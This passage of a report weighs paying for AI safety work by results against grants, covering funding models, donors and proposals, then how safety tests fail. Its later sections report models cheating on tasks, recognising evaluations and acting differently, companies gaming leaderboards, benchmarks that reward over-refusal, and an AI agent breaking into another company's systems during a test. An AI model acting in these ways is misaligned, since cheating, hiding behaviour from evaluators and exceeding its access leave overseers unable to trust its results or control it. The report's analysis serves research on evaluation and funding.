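Duplication is worthwhile when the teams' chances of success are independent, as in the example of three COVID-19 contracts. But if all three teams rely on one scientific assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 50%. The director of a managed programme can tell the third team to try something else, but a funder making an open offer can't.

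Competition also discourages teams from sharing what they learn. This matters most when one team's progress would help the others, or when each has skills that the others lack. A joint venture or a managed programme can require teams to share data. A funder that prefers a prize can reward intermediate results only if the winners publish them.

Sharing causes a different problem if the funder pays only for the finished product. One team may make the crucial early discovery, and another may use it to collect the reward. Patents sometimes protect the first team. Where they don't, Clancy and colleagues recommend paying for each stage separately.

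An AMC may also be a poor fit for the people or institutions involved. University scientists doing basic research are unlikely to respond much to a reward for sales. American agencies generally have to spend their money within a fixed period, so they may need an outside body to hold an AMC fund. And officials may struggle to defend a scheme that produces no visible results for years, even if companies are working hard in response to it.

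### Combining grants with payment for results

Since push funding and pull funding have different weaknesses, a funder might do best to use both. Sayed and Snyder (2026), in *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, work out the cheapest combination in a formal model. Each firm knows its own research cost *c* and its own chance of success *p*, but the funder knows only how these vary across firms. The funder offers every firm that tries a grant *R*, and every firm that succeeds an expected reward *x*. A firm takes part if

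R + px ≥ c

For a funder who wants a chosen probability of at least one success, the offer with the lowest expected cost almost always includes some pull funding.

Suppose half the firms are strong, with an 80% chance of success, and half are weak, with a 20% chance, and both kinds face the same range of costs. The funder already offers a grant and is deciding whether to increase it by $1,000 or add a $2,000 reward for success. Firms already taking part succeed half the time on average, so either change costs about $1,000 for each of them. The larger grant attracts strong and weak firms equally. The reward is worth $1,600 on average to a strong firm but only $400 to a weak one, so it attracts about four strong firms for every weak one. The firms attracted by the reward succeed 68% of the time on average, compared with 50% for those attracted by the larger grant.

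Pull funding also overpays firms with low costs and a high chance of success, which would have taken part for much less, and the overpayment grows with the reward. Whether the funder should also offer a grant depends on how costs are distributed across firms. If costs are spread evenly over a range, and the reward is smaller than the highest cost, pull funding alone is cheapest. If many firms have low costs and a long tail of firms have high ones, adding a grant can be cheaper.

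Some funders can offer only pull funding or only grants. Pull funding is cheaper when there are many firms, or when the funder can accept a modest chance of success. Grants are cheaper when the funder needs nearly every firm to try, because some of those firms will be unlikely to succeed. A firm with a 1% chance of success and a cost of $1 million would need a reward of $100 million to justify trying, but a grant of $1 million would cover its cost.

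Sayed and Snyder also show that a shared pot reduces the amount the funder has to set aside. An AMC fund is one example of a shared pot. Suppose two firms each have a 50% chance of success, and each needs to expect $10 million if it succeeds. Two separate prizes would require $20 million in reserve. A shared pot of $13.3 million gives the firms the same incentive, since a successful firm gets all of it if the other fails and half if both succeed.

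The model assumes that firms have enough cash to do the research and that they spend grants honestly. If firms lack cash, the grant has to be larger. If they might misuse the grant, pull funding looks better. Kremer described how theft and diversion plagued a $60 million American aid programme for a malaria vaccine.

The model also assumes that the funder can specify the innovation in advance. Its case for always including some pull funding therefore doesn't conflict with the framework's advice on AI safety, where the funder may not know what to reward.

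### Applying the questions to real schemes

The framework fits the American COVID-19 purchase contracts well, because all three answers were yes by July 2020.

It fits the pneumococcal pilot less well, even though Clancy and colleagues use it as their example of an AMC. Two vaccines were nearly finished, so all three answers were yes, which favours ordinary contracts. But the donors couldn't tell which newcomers would succeed later. They might have done better to buy the early doses by contract and keep an open offer for newcomers.

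Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are matters of degree. The Center for Global Development's *The Atlas of Innovation*, which introduces an online version of the framework, asks *how clearly* the funder can describe the problem, the solution and the team. This is more realistic, but the funder must still decide how much clarity is enough. A funder that is too confident may pay for a product that meets the specification but helps nobody, while one that is too cautious will keep giving grants when it could have paid only for success.

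Nobody has yet tested whether funders who follow the framework get better results, and Clancy and colleagues suggest this as future work. The research group Rethink Priorities reviewed the economic theory and found no apparent consensus about when to choose prizes over grants or patents. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes and so has little reason to understate their value, reports more agreement that prizes work best alongside other funding.

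A funder can often make the choice easier by dividing a field into parts. With malaria, it could give grants for basic research on the immune system, offer an AMC for a vaccine, and sign a manufacturing contract once a good vaccine exists. A funder may be able to divide AI safety in the same way, using grants for open-ended research and an AMC for any product it can specify. But donors might put most of their money into the parts that are easiest to specify, even if the others matter more.

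## Who has proposed paying for AI safety by results, and why?

Only a few people have proposed paying for AI safety by results, most of them in blog posts or essay contest entries written in 2026. They argue that companies have too little reason to pay for safety themselves, and some add that donors will soon have more money than grantmakers can spend well.

### Why developers may spend too little on safety

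ZEW argues that developers profit from more capable systems but pay for only a fraction of the harm these systems do to others. Its examples include disinformation, easier access to details of biochemical weapons, and small errors in healthcare or the courts that do great harm because so many people use the same system.

Safety findings also help rivals that did not pay for them, since anyone can use a published method for free. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, which describes a philanthropic programme, gives a similar reason for funding academics. It argues that companies often have weaker incentives to do foundational safety research than to improve their products, especially when the benefits are widely spread or far off.

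Weak liability and free copying make each other worse. Suppose a $15 million research project would prevent $100 million of harm. Four developers would each cause a quarter of that harm and, through lawsuits and lost customers, bear a fifth of what they cause. A developer that paid for the research alone would save itself $5 million, so it wouldn't spend the $15 million.

Developers could also fund the research without donors. If courts made each developer pay for all the harm it caused, one developer would save $25 million, enough to fund the research by itself. If liability stayed the same but the four developers shared the cost of the research, they would save $20 million between them, which is also enough to cover it.

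The industry does have a shared fund of just over $10 million, described in Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. It began in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It has made two rounds of grants and will spend the rest on narrow research projects. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of a non-profit funding platform, put the world's spending on AI at 100 to 1,000 times its spending on safety. We can't infer from that ratio how much safety spending would be enough, but $10 million is very little for companies of this size to pool.

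### What companies already pay for

Companies buy some safety without help from donors. A bank won't use a chatbot that reveals its customers' balances, insurers can refuse to cover reckless developers, and regulators can fine them. ZEW accepts part of this, describing liability as a tax on unsafe systems that gives companies a reason to make them safer.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Public pressure can also lead companies to fund safety work. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help protect essential American services from cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Two months earlier, during a test, one of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems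 of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The promised help includes AI tools, so the programme may also win OpenAI customers.

The market-failure argument is therefore weak for safety features that customers can see and want. It is much stronger for harms so large that no company could pay the damages, because a developer can't lose more than it owns. It is also stronger for work that is useful only if it is independent of the developer. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, the largest funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving, lists some of the gaps it sees. They include a credible scorecard of AI companies, more outside auditors, and technology for checking whether parties to an AI agreement are complying. A developer has little reason to pay for a scorecard on which it might do badly.

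The Hugging Face break-in shows how companies can benefit from independent work that donors fund. OpenAI called in two outside groups afterwards. One of them, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. OpenAI could call on experienced investigators at short notice partly because a donor was already supporting them.

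### Who pays now, and who may pay soon

Nearly all the outside money for AI safety comes as grants. The British government's AI Security Institute leads one of the larger public programmes, the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and has grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 teams applied in the first round. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped them improve their plans and budgets, and 60 received grants. The £27 million must also cover later rounds.

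Coefficient Giving works on a much larger scale. It expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from its main partner, Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also advises dozens of other donors.

Far more money may become available. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out how much of the company's stock might go to charity. The table also includes the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The figure for the foundation's value comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), an essay by Nan Ransohoff, who helped launch Frontier.

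| Source | Estimated value | Share price or valuation used | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion | OpenAI at $850 billion, May 2026 | Its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $87.64 a share | No timetable for giving the money away |
| Anthropic employees' pledges, with the company's matching gifts | $76 billion | $95 a share | Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
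| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | $83 a share | Not legally binding, and the founders must hold some shares for up to a year |

The widely quoted forecast of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in new giving also comes from Ransohoff's essay. In May she valued the OpenAI Foundation and the pledges of Anthropic's founders and staff at about $370 billion and assumed that donors would spend a tenth of it each year. For the higher figure, she assumed that both companies would double in value and donors would spend 15%. She calls the estimate "napkin math" and lists several risks, including a collapse like that of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose failure in 2022 also ended its founders' charitable fund.

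Rich people also often give more slowly than they promise. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* calls the industry's record with windfalls mixed.

It's also unclear how much of the new money will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund may give little, since Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company and suggests helping workers who lose out to AI as one use for the fund. The OpenAI Foundation lists "AI resilience" as one of three priority programmes, alongside curing diseases. An AI-generated article on a Chinese financial site, *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), reports that almost all of the roughly $41 million the foundation gave in 2025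 went to American community non-profits, and that it approved $1 billion of grants in 2026.

Still, a small share would transform the field. A tenth of Ransohoff's lower forecast would give safety $3.7 billion a year, nearly four times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026 from its main partner's money. But that funding would shrink if AI shares fell. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would therefore depend on how highly investors value those companies.

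### The shortage of grantmakers

A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide choose AI safety grants full-time. The grantmaker spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. A broader count that included programme leaders and advisers came to 70 to 90.

Coefficient Giving's recruitment post gives a better idea of what one more person can do. The organisation expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. It says that if it hires one person fewer, the money usually goes unspent for another year. It often hires fewer people than planned, and it extended this round's application deadline because too few people had applied.

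Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, distinguishes passive grantmaking, in which the funder evaluates the proposals that arrive, from active grantmaking, in which the funder sets out to create projects that don't exist yet. For an active grant, Coefficient Giving's staff identify a gap, find someone to start an organisation that could fill it, and help that person get going. This takes far more staff time per dollar than evaluating proposals, and Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals to make room for it.

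Several supporters of pull funding think it would avoid this problem. One argued, in a Manifund essay contest on managing the coming money, that grantmaking grows with the number of staff, so hiring can't keep up when the money grows tenfold. A funder paying for results could announce what it wants and let strangers come forward.

This is true of an open offer with a fixed price, but less so of pull funding in general. Frontier pays mostly on delivery, but its staff have to vet every supplier. About sixteen people ran it, and its buyers contracted $679 million in about four and a half years. That is roughly $10 million per staff member per year, a third of the minimum that Coefficient Giving expects from a new grantmaker. The pneumococcal pilot allocated $1.3 billion through eight agreements because a formula set each company's share. But experts had spent years working out the terms, and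 Gavi already had people who knew how to buy vaccines.

### What people have proposed

ZEW made the earliest detailed proposal, in December 2024. Under it, the European Union would publish a series of milestones, each combining a level of safety with a level of general performance. The performance requirement would exclude models that are safe only because they refuse to answer anything. The first developer to reach a milestone would receive a reward fixed in advance, and the others could compete for the next one. Any company or university could enter, though the EU might restrict the scheme to European institutions or require entrants to publish their models. A board of experts would advise on the milestones and rewards, and the organisers would survey potential entrants about how much money they needed.

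ZEW hopes the rewards would make progress in safety more predictable. Investors put billions into AI partly because developers could show that more data and computing power reliably made models better. If somebody found a similar pattern for safety, companies could invest in safety with more confidence. Nobody knows whether such a pattern exists, but a milestone scheme would pay people to look for it.

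The scheme amounts to a series of inducement prizes, since the winner takes the whole reward for each milestone and nobody has to buy the model. ZEW's main example of a safety measure, reducing factual errors, is a poor choice for public money. Customers already want accurate answers, so developers would work on accuracy without a prize. A milestone for resisting attempts to get help with a biological weapon would fit ZEW's market-failure argument better, because most of the potential victims are not customers.

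In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel held an essay contest on what entrants would do if they ran the OpenAI Foundation. One entrant, who posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, proposed that the foundation commit billions of dollars to safety prizes. It would first spend a few million dollars deciding what to pay for. It would collect ideas through small contests, then ask safety researchers to put a price on each outcome, perhaps by giving them play money to divide among the options. Lawyers, economists and forecasters would check which outcomes a contract could cover.

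The author wants to use the profit motive to build new organisations. If the prize for a cheap way to prevent the theft of AI models were large enough, investors would fund promising teams in return for a share of the winnings. Those teams would attract ambitious managers who would never apply for a grant. The author concedes that these people would care more about the prize than about safety, and might leave once they had won it.

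A reader replied that many alignment problems have no reliable measure of success, and that an AI system may already be able to work on those that do. This is a serious objection to the larger prizes, because if an AI can try thousands of solutions and score each one, the funder may do better to pay for the computing power directly. The author answered that some goals are easy to define even when nobody can see how to reach them, and that AI systems are worst at such problems. A plausible example is a security device that no expert team can break into, since each test takes people, hardware and time.

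The Manifund contest entry is the proposal closest to an AMC. Donors would top up the price that qualifying AI laboratories pay a vendor for a safety tool that meets a published specification, up to a fixed total. The entry suggests tools for examining the inner workings of models, systems for outside audits, and secure computing clusters. It doesn't specify the size of the top-up, the laboratories' share of the price, or who would judge the tools.

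The laboratories' share would matter because laboratories are very different customers from the poor countries that bought pneumococcal vaccine, which wanted it but couldn't afford the full price. A large AI developer can easily afford a safety tool, so if it hasn't bought one, it probably expects little benefit. A top-up can still change that decision by lowering the price. But the market test would favour tools that laboratories like using, and a laboratory may prefer a lenient auditor to a strict one.

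Delaney compared several areas of AI safety in July 2026 and thought the most promising was technology for verifying how people use AI chips. One suggestion is an AMC for a set number of devices that would let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. The funder could also offer a simpler prize for a working prototype. Governments might want such devices to enforce an agreement, but data-centre owners have no commercial reason to install them.

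Delaney is less hopeful about a prize for solving alignment itself. Progress will probably come in many small steps by different people, and Delaney thinks one large prize at the end would be a poor way to reward it. A donor could still offer billions for a solution, to be paid only if a varied panel of safety researchers agreed with great confidence that someone had found one.

One commenter on Delaney's essay suggested paying for results without specifying them in advance. Ten successive juries would look back at each of the ten years from 2027. For each year, every jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well, for a total of $1 billion. Later juries could correct earlier ones' mistakes, but people would have to guess what a jury would value many years later.

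Delaney also gives two reasons why results-based funding might particularly suit people who made their money from AI. Some researchers don't want to take grants from employees of the companies they study, and might feel more comfortable winning a prize from independent judges under published rules. The donors' investments may also grow quickly while they wait to pay. Suppose a donor has $1 million in shares that double in a year. A research team that needs $1 million now could borrow it at 15% and repay the loan a year later with $1.15 million from the donor, who would have $850,000 left.

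As another commenter pointed out, this works only if the donor earns more than the team's backers require. If the backers could also double their money elsewhere, they would want $2 million, and the donor would gain nothing by waiting. The donor's shares may also fall. Anthropic's closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 on their third.

As of December 2026, no one had publicly announced a funded AMC based on any of these proposals. The Center for Global Development has listed seven designs for AI donors to fund, but none is for AI safety. Britain's planned AMC would buy AI hardware, not products that protect people from AI. The Center also wants donors to set up a permanent "AMC bank" to write standard contracts, arrange independent checks and make payments. This could help with safety products too, because sponsors would not have to build an institution for each one,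 but someone would still have to write the specifications.

### The case for hiring more grantmakers

A simpler response to the shortage of grantmakers is to hire more of them. If each directed $30 million to $100 million a year, 37 to 123 new grantmakers could handle the extra $3.7 billion a year in the example above. Even if each cost $300,000 a year, 123 of them would cost $37 million, or 1% of the money they directed. That would be a big expansion for a field with perhaps 60 grantmakers, but a modest one by the standards of most industries.

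It is harder to find people whom donors trust with so much money. Coefficient Giving has hired successful grantmakers straight out of university, but it can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Kim is helping to develop a training course for grantmakers, which may ease the shortage but can't quickly produce senior staff.

One commenter on the recruitment post doubted that the shortage was real and named five organisations that could each use more money, including METR and Apollo, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires people for a month or two to investigate applicants and then gives away millions of dollars. If that works, Coefficient Giving could do the same and spend its money much faster.

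Coefficient Giving replied that some of these organisations wanted to rely on it less, others could spend more but not well enough to meet its standard, and some were waiting for its staff to review them. It also expected the new hires to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. Part of the bottleneck is therefore a choice, because a funder with more money than staff could lower its standard for groups it already knows, or accept that quick decisions will sometimes be wrong.

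Grantmakers can also fund people before anyone can write a specification for their work. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Its first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder paying only for results would have had to define a good safety researcher in advance, and the students would have had to find the first $250,000 themselves.

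The two approaches overlap most on technology for verifying AI agreements. Coefficient Giving wants to find people to start projects in this area, while Delaney wants to offer a reward to anyone who builds a suitable device. A grantmaker could get one team working within months, but would have to pick the right one. An open offer might attract a chip company the grantmaker had never considered, but someone would first have to specify what the device must do. A funder could pay an initial team to build a prototype, then use the lessons from that work to write the specification.

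## Why is safety research hard to pay for by results?

To sell a vaccine, a company runs a trial in which some people get the vaccine and others don't, and counts how many in each group fall ill. Once a regulator has checked the data, the funder mostly has to count doses.

Most AI safety research ends in a paper, which might report that a new training method makes models less likely to deceive their users. There is no agreed standard trial for such a claim, no regulator that licenses training methods, and no equivalent of a vaccine dose to count. Vaccine trials also measure the illness itself, whereas many of the harms that worry safety researchers haven't happened yet, so they have to rely on tests that they hope would predict those harms.

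### Paying for one task when two matter

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. ZEW gives the example of a safety test that checks whether a model avoids certain keywords. Developers could train the model to avoid those words without stopping it from producing unsafe content in other ways.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the underlying problem in 1991 with a model of a worker who has several tasks. In its simplest form there are two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. Suppose a safety researcher spends *a* hours a week raising a method's score on a published test, and *b* hours checking whether the method also works outside the test. The funder can see the score but not the checking. The week's work is worth

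$1,000 × (√a + √b)

The researcher is content to work 40 hours and doesn't mind how they are divided. Each hour beyond 40 is more tiring than the last, and the total personal cost of the extra hours is $2.50 × (a + b − 40)². On a flat salary, the researcher works 40 hours and splits them equally, as the funder asks, producing work worth $8,944.

Now the funder adds a bonus of $50 for each hour spent on the score. Checking earns no bonus, so the researcher stops doing it. The researcher also works longer, stopping at 50 hours because beyond that the bonus no longer makes up for the extra effort. The week's work is now worth $7,071 to the funder, a fifth less than before, even though the researcher works a quarter more hours. A bonus of only $1 would be worse still, because the researcher would stop checking but hardly work any longer.

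Researchers often care whether their work is sound and would keep doing some checking without pay. But supporters of large safety prizes hope to attract investors and managers who would never apply for a grant, and those people have less reason to do unpaid checking.

When an important task can't be measured, one remedy is to pay a flat salary, which in research usually means a grant. Another is to give the tasks to different people. The funder could pay one team for its score and a second team to find cases where the method fails. ZEW proposes something similar for its milestones. Outsiders would try to make each model misbehave (red teaming), and others would judge whether they had succeeded. If the testers use many different approaches, a developer can't easily prepare for all of them. Red teaming of this kind is probably the best available defense against gaming, although ZEW acknowledges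 that researchers are still working out how to do it well.

### How companies gamed a public leaderboard

ZEW's milestones also require general performance. To measure it, ZEW suggests public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. ZEW called the site "pretty robust" and hard to game.

Four months later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much this could raise a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models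 between them.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error, which was about 21 points either way. If that is the usual 95% margin, a company that entered 27 identical copies and kept only the best score would gain about 21 points on average by luck alone. Meta's versions weren't identical, so Meta could also have gained by choosing the one that best suited the Arena's voters.

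Companies can train for the Arena too. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test closely related to the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra Arena data did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena, and their data ends in April 2025. Still, ZEW was too optimistic, because a site with millions of votes was easy to exploit through its rules about who could enter and withdraw.

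A funder could fix those rules fairly easily. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of versions a company can test at once. It is harder to stop companies from training for the test. A funder can publish the kinds of questions the test will ask and keep the questions themselves secret, as examination boards do. But suppliers must then trust a test they can't inspect, and they may doubt that the funder will pay. Outsiders also can't easily check a secret test for mistakes or favouritism. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators for this reason.

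### Safety benchmarks that measure something else

A supplier can also pass a test honestly without making anything safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether popular safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) mostly measured how capable a model was. They combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on that score and on the safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

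| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups of people alike | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text-based games | −0.50 |
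| Sycophancy | It doesn't just agree with the user | −0.67 |

A reward for a high score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA would have achieved very little, because developers were going to build more capable models anyway, and those models would have scored higher without any safety research. On two other benchmarks, more capable models did worse, so a developer would probably have had to work deliberately on the problem to raise its score.

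A funder can avoid some of this by paying for a method instead of a model. It would test the same model with and without the method, so nobody could earn the reward just by building a larger model. For example, Ren and colleagues studied the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When they compared different models, the score almost entirely tracked accuracy. They think it may still isolate calibration when researchers compare several techniques on a single model.

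In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others with the same label, though the relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. In one widely reported bias benchmark, models read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

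Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently. They caution that this doesn't make the benchmarks bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several separate things. But it does mean that a funder's choice of benchmark can determine who gets the money.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the differences can be for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Of the 18 models in the study, Llama-3.1-8B did best at not carrying out harmful tasks but worst at recognising harmless behaviour. It labelled as unsafe 96% of the harmless records it read.

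One of the benchmarks in that comparison, R-Judge, would reward a supplier for doing no work at all. It asks a model to read records of what agents did and pick out the unsafe ones. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time:

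F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than the program, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Averaging the accuracy on safe records with the accuracy on unsafe records would fix this, because the program would then score 0.5, the same as guessing. Before promising any money, a funder should run the simplest entry it can think of through its own test.

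A similar trade-off appears when a test rewards models for refusing dangerous requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight benchmarks across 134 models and found that models that refused dangerous requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A specification therefore needs to limit both the dangerous requests a model answers and the harmless ones it refuses, as ZEW's performance requirement partly does.

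ZEW argues that measures needn't be perfect, since imperfect ones have already guided billions of dollars of investment in more capable AI. But those investors also had customers, so if a model scored well and then disappointed its users, weak sales would eventually expose the problem. A safety funder often has no customers whose choices would reveal a bad test. Clancy and colleagues warn that if a funder's target is too broad, most of the work it rewards can miss its real goal. They suggest the funder may then do better to let well-informed researchers choose their own direction.

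### Models that can tell they are being tested

Unlike vaccines, AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three large American developers did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models showed almost no such awareness until recently, but nearly caught up with American ones within months.

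Whether a model recognises a test matters for payment only if the model then behaves differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in November 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models, cheated much less when told that its task was part of a benchmark. The task had a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When a line in the instructions explained that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model took the shortcut in only 7% of runs. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version only from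 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and its author calls it very tentative.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved its score substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

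A funder can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a few points from every score, because the error may go either way. Developers don't yet know how large the error is for their own models. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. A contract also couldn't simply require a model to be unaware of tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

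Payment could make the problem worse. A developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes may end up with one that is good at recognising the test, even if nobody intended that.

The most promising way to make tests harder for a model to recognize is to make them more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that removes identifying details from real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model continue them. But the developer usually owns the conversations, so an outside funder would need its cooperation. Ordinary conversations will also contain few of the rare, disastrous situations that a safety funder may care about most.

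### When a test lets unsound work through

Even a valid test that nobody games makes mistakes, and these matter most when good entries are rare. Suppose 20 teams each submit a safety method and only 2 are sound. The test passes 90% of sound methods and 10% of unsound ones. On average it passes 1.8 of the 2 sound methods and 1.8 of the 18 unsound ones, so half the payouts go to unsound work. If each reward is $1 million, the funder pays $2 million per sound method.

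A large reward could also attract many more weak entries. The table shows what happens if another 80 teams submit unsound methods, and what happens if every method must also pass a second test with the same error rates.

| Entries | Tests | Sound methods paid | Unsound methods paid | Share of payouts for sound work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 20 | Two | 1.62 | 0.18 | 90% |
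| 100 | One | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% |
| 100 | Two | 1.62 | 0.98 | 62% |

The second test helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two benchmarks that miss the same flaws would pass the same unsound methods. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks scored by AI judges tended to produce similar rankings even when they were meant to measure different things. The funder should therefore choose a second test that works differently, such as having a hostile team try to break the method.

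The funder can also discourage weak entries by requiring a deposit that teams lose if their method fails the test. With a $1 million reward and one test, an unsound method has an expected payout of $100,000, so a team would profit on average from submitting one that cost less than that to produce. A $150,000 deposit would turn that payout into an expected loss of $35,000. A team with a sound method would still expect $885,000, before the cost of its research. But the deposit would also keep out good teams that don't have $150,000 to spare.

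Vaccine funders face the same problem, but large trials are expensive, so companies have a reason to drop hopeless candidates early. A plausible safety paper costs far less to produce, so researchers have less reason to drop weak ideas.

### Experts and AI systems as judges

If no test is good enough, a funder can ask a panel of experts to judge the results. The experts can notice a trick that the specification doesn't cover and recognise a useful result that nobody thought to ask for.

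Experts who can judge safety research are scarce. If a prize attracted 800 entries, about as many as the Alignment Project's first round received, and three experts each spent two days on every entry, the judging would take 4,800 working days, or more than 20 years of one person's time. A quick first screening would save most of that time, but it might also reject the unfamiliar ideas that an open offer is supposed to find. For research that needs expert judgement, pull funding may do little to relieve the shortage of grantmakers, because the same people would have to judge the results.

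Delaney also warns that entrants can work out what the judges like and try to impress them instead of doing good work. If a panel is known to favour a particular theory of how AI systems go wrong, teams will present their work in terms of that theory, whether or not it helps. A varied panel would make this harder, as would judges who don't know whose work they are reading.

Delaney suggests that future AI systems could do much of the judging, which is one reason to pay later instead of making grants now. Current systems aren't ready to judge alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that the research group Epoch AI does itself, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. An AI judge might also favour writing that resembles its own, so an entry written with the same model could beat a better one written without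 it.

Human judges also make mistakes. In peralice's experiments, a grader marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming the model's explanations, peralice thought the grader was faulty, but a closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations didn't match those in the code.

A funder could use AI systems to rerun experiments, compare a paper's claims with its code and look for missing data. This would save a lot of time, but experts would still have to decide whether the result mattered. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that judging realistic work took more effort.

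### Failures and slow discoveries

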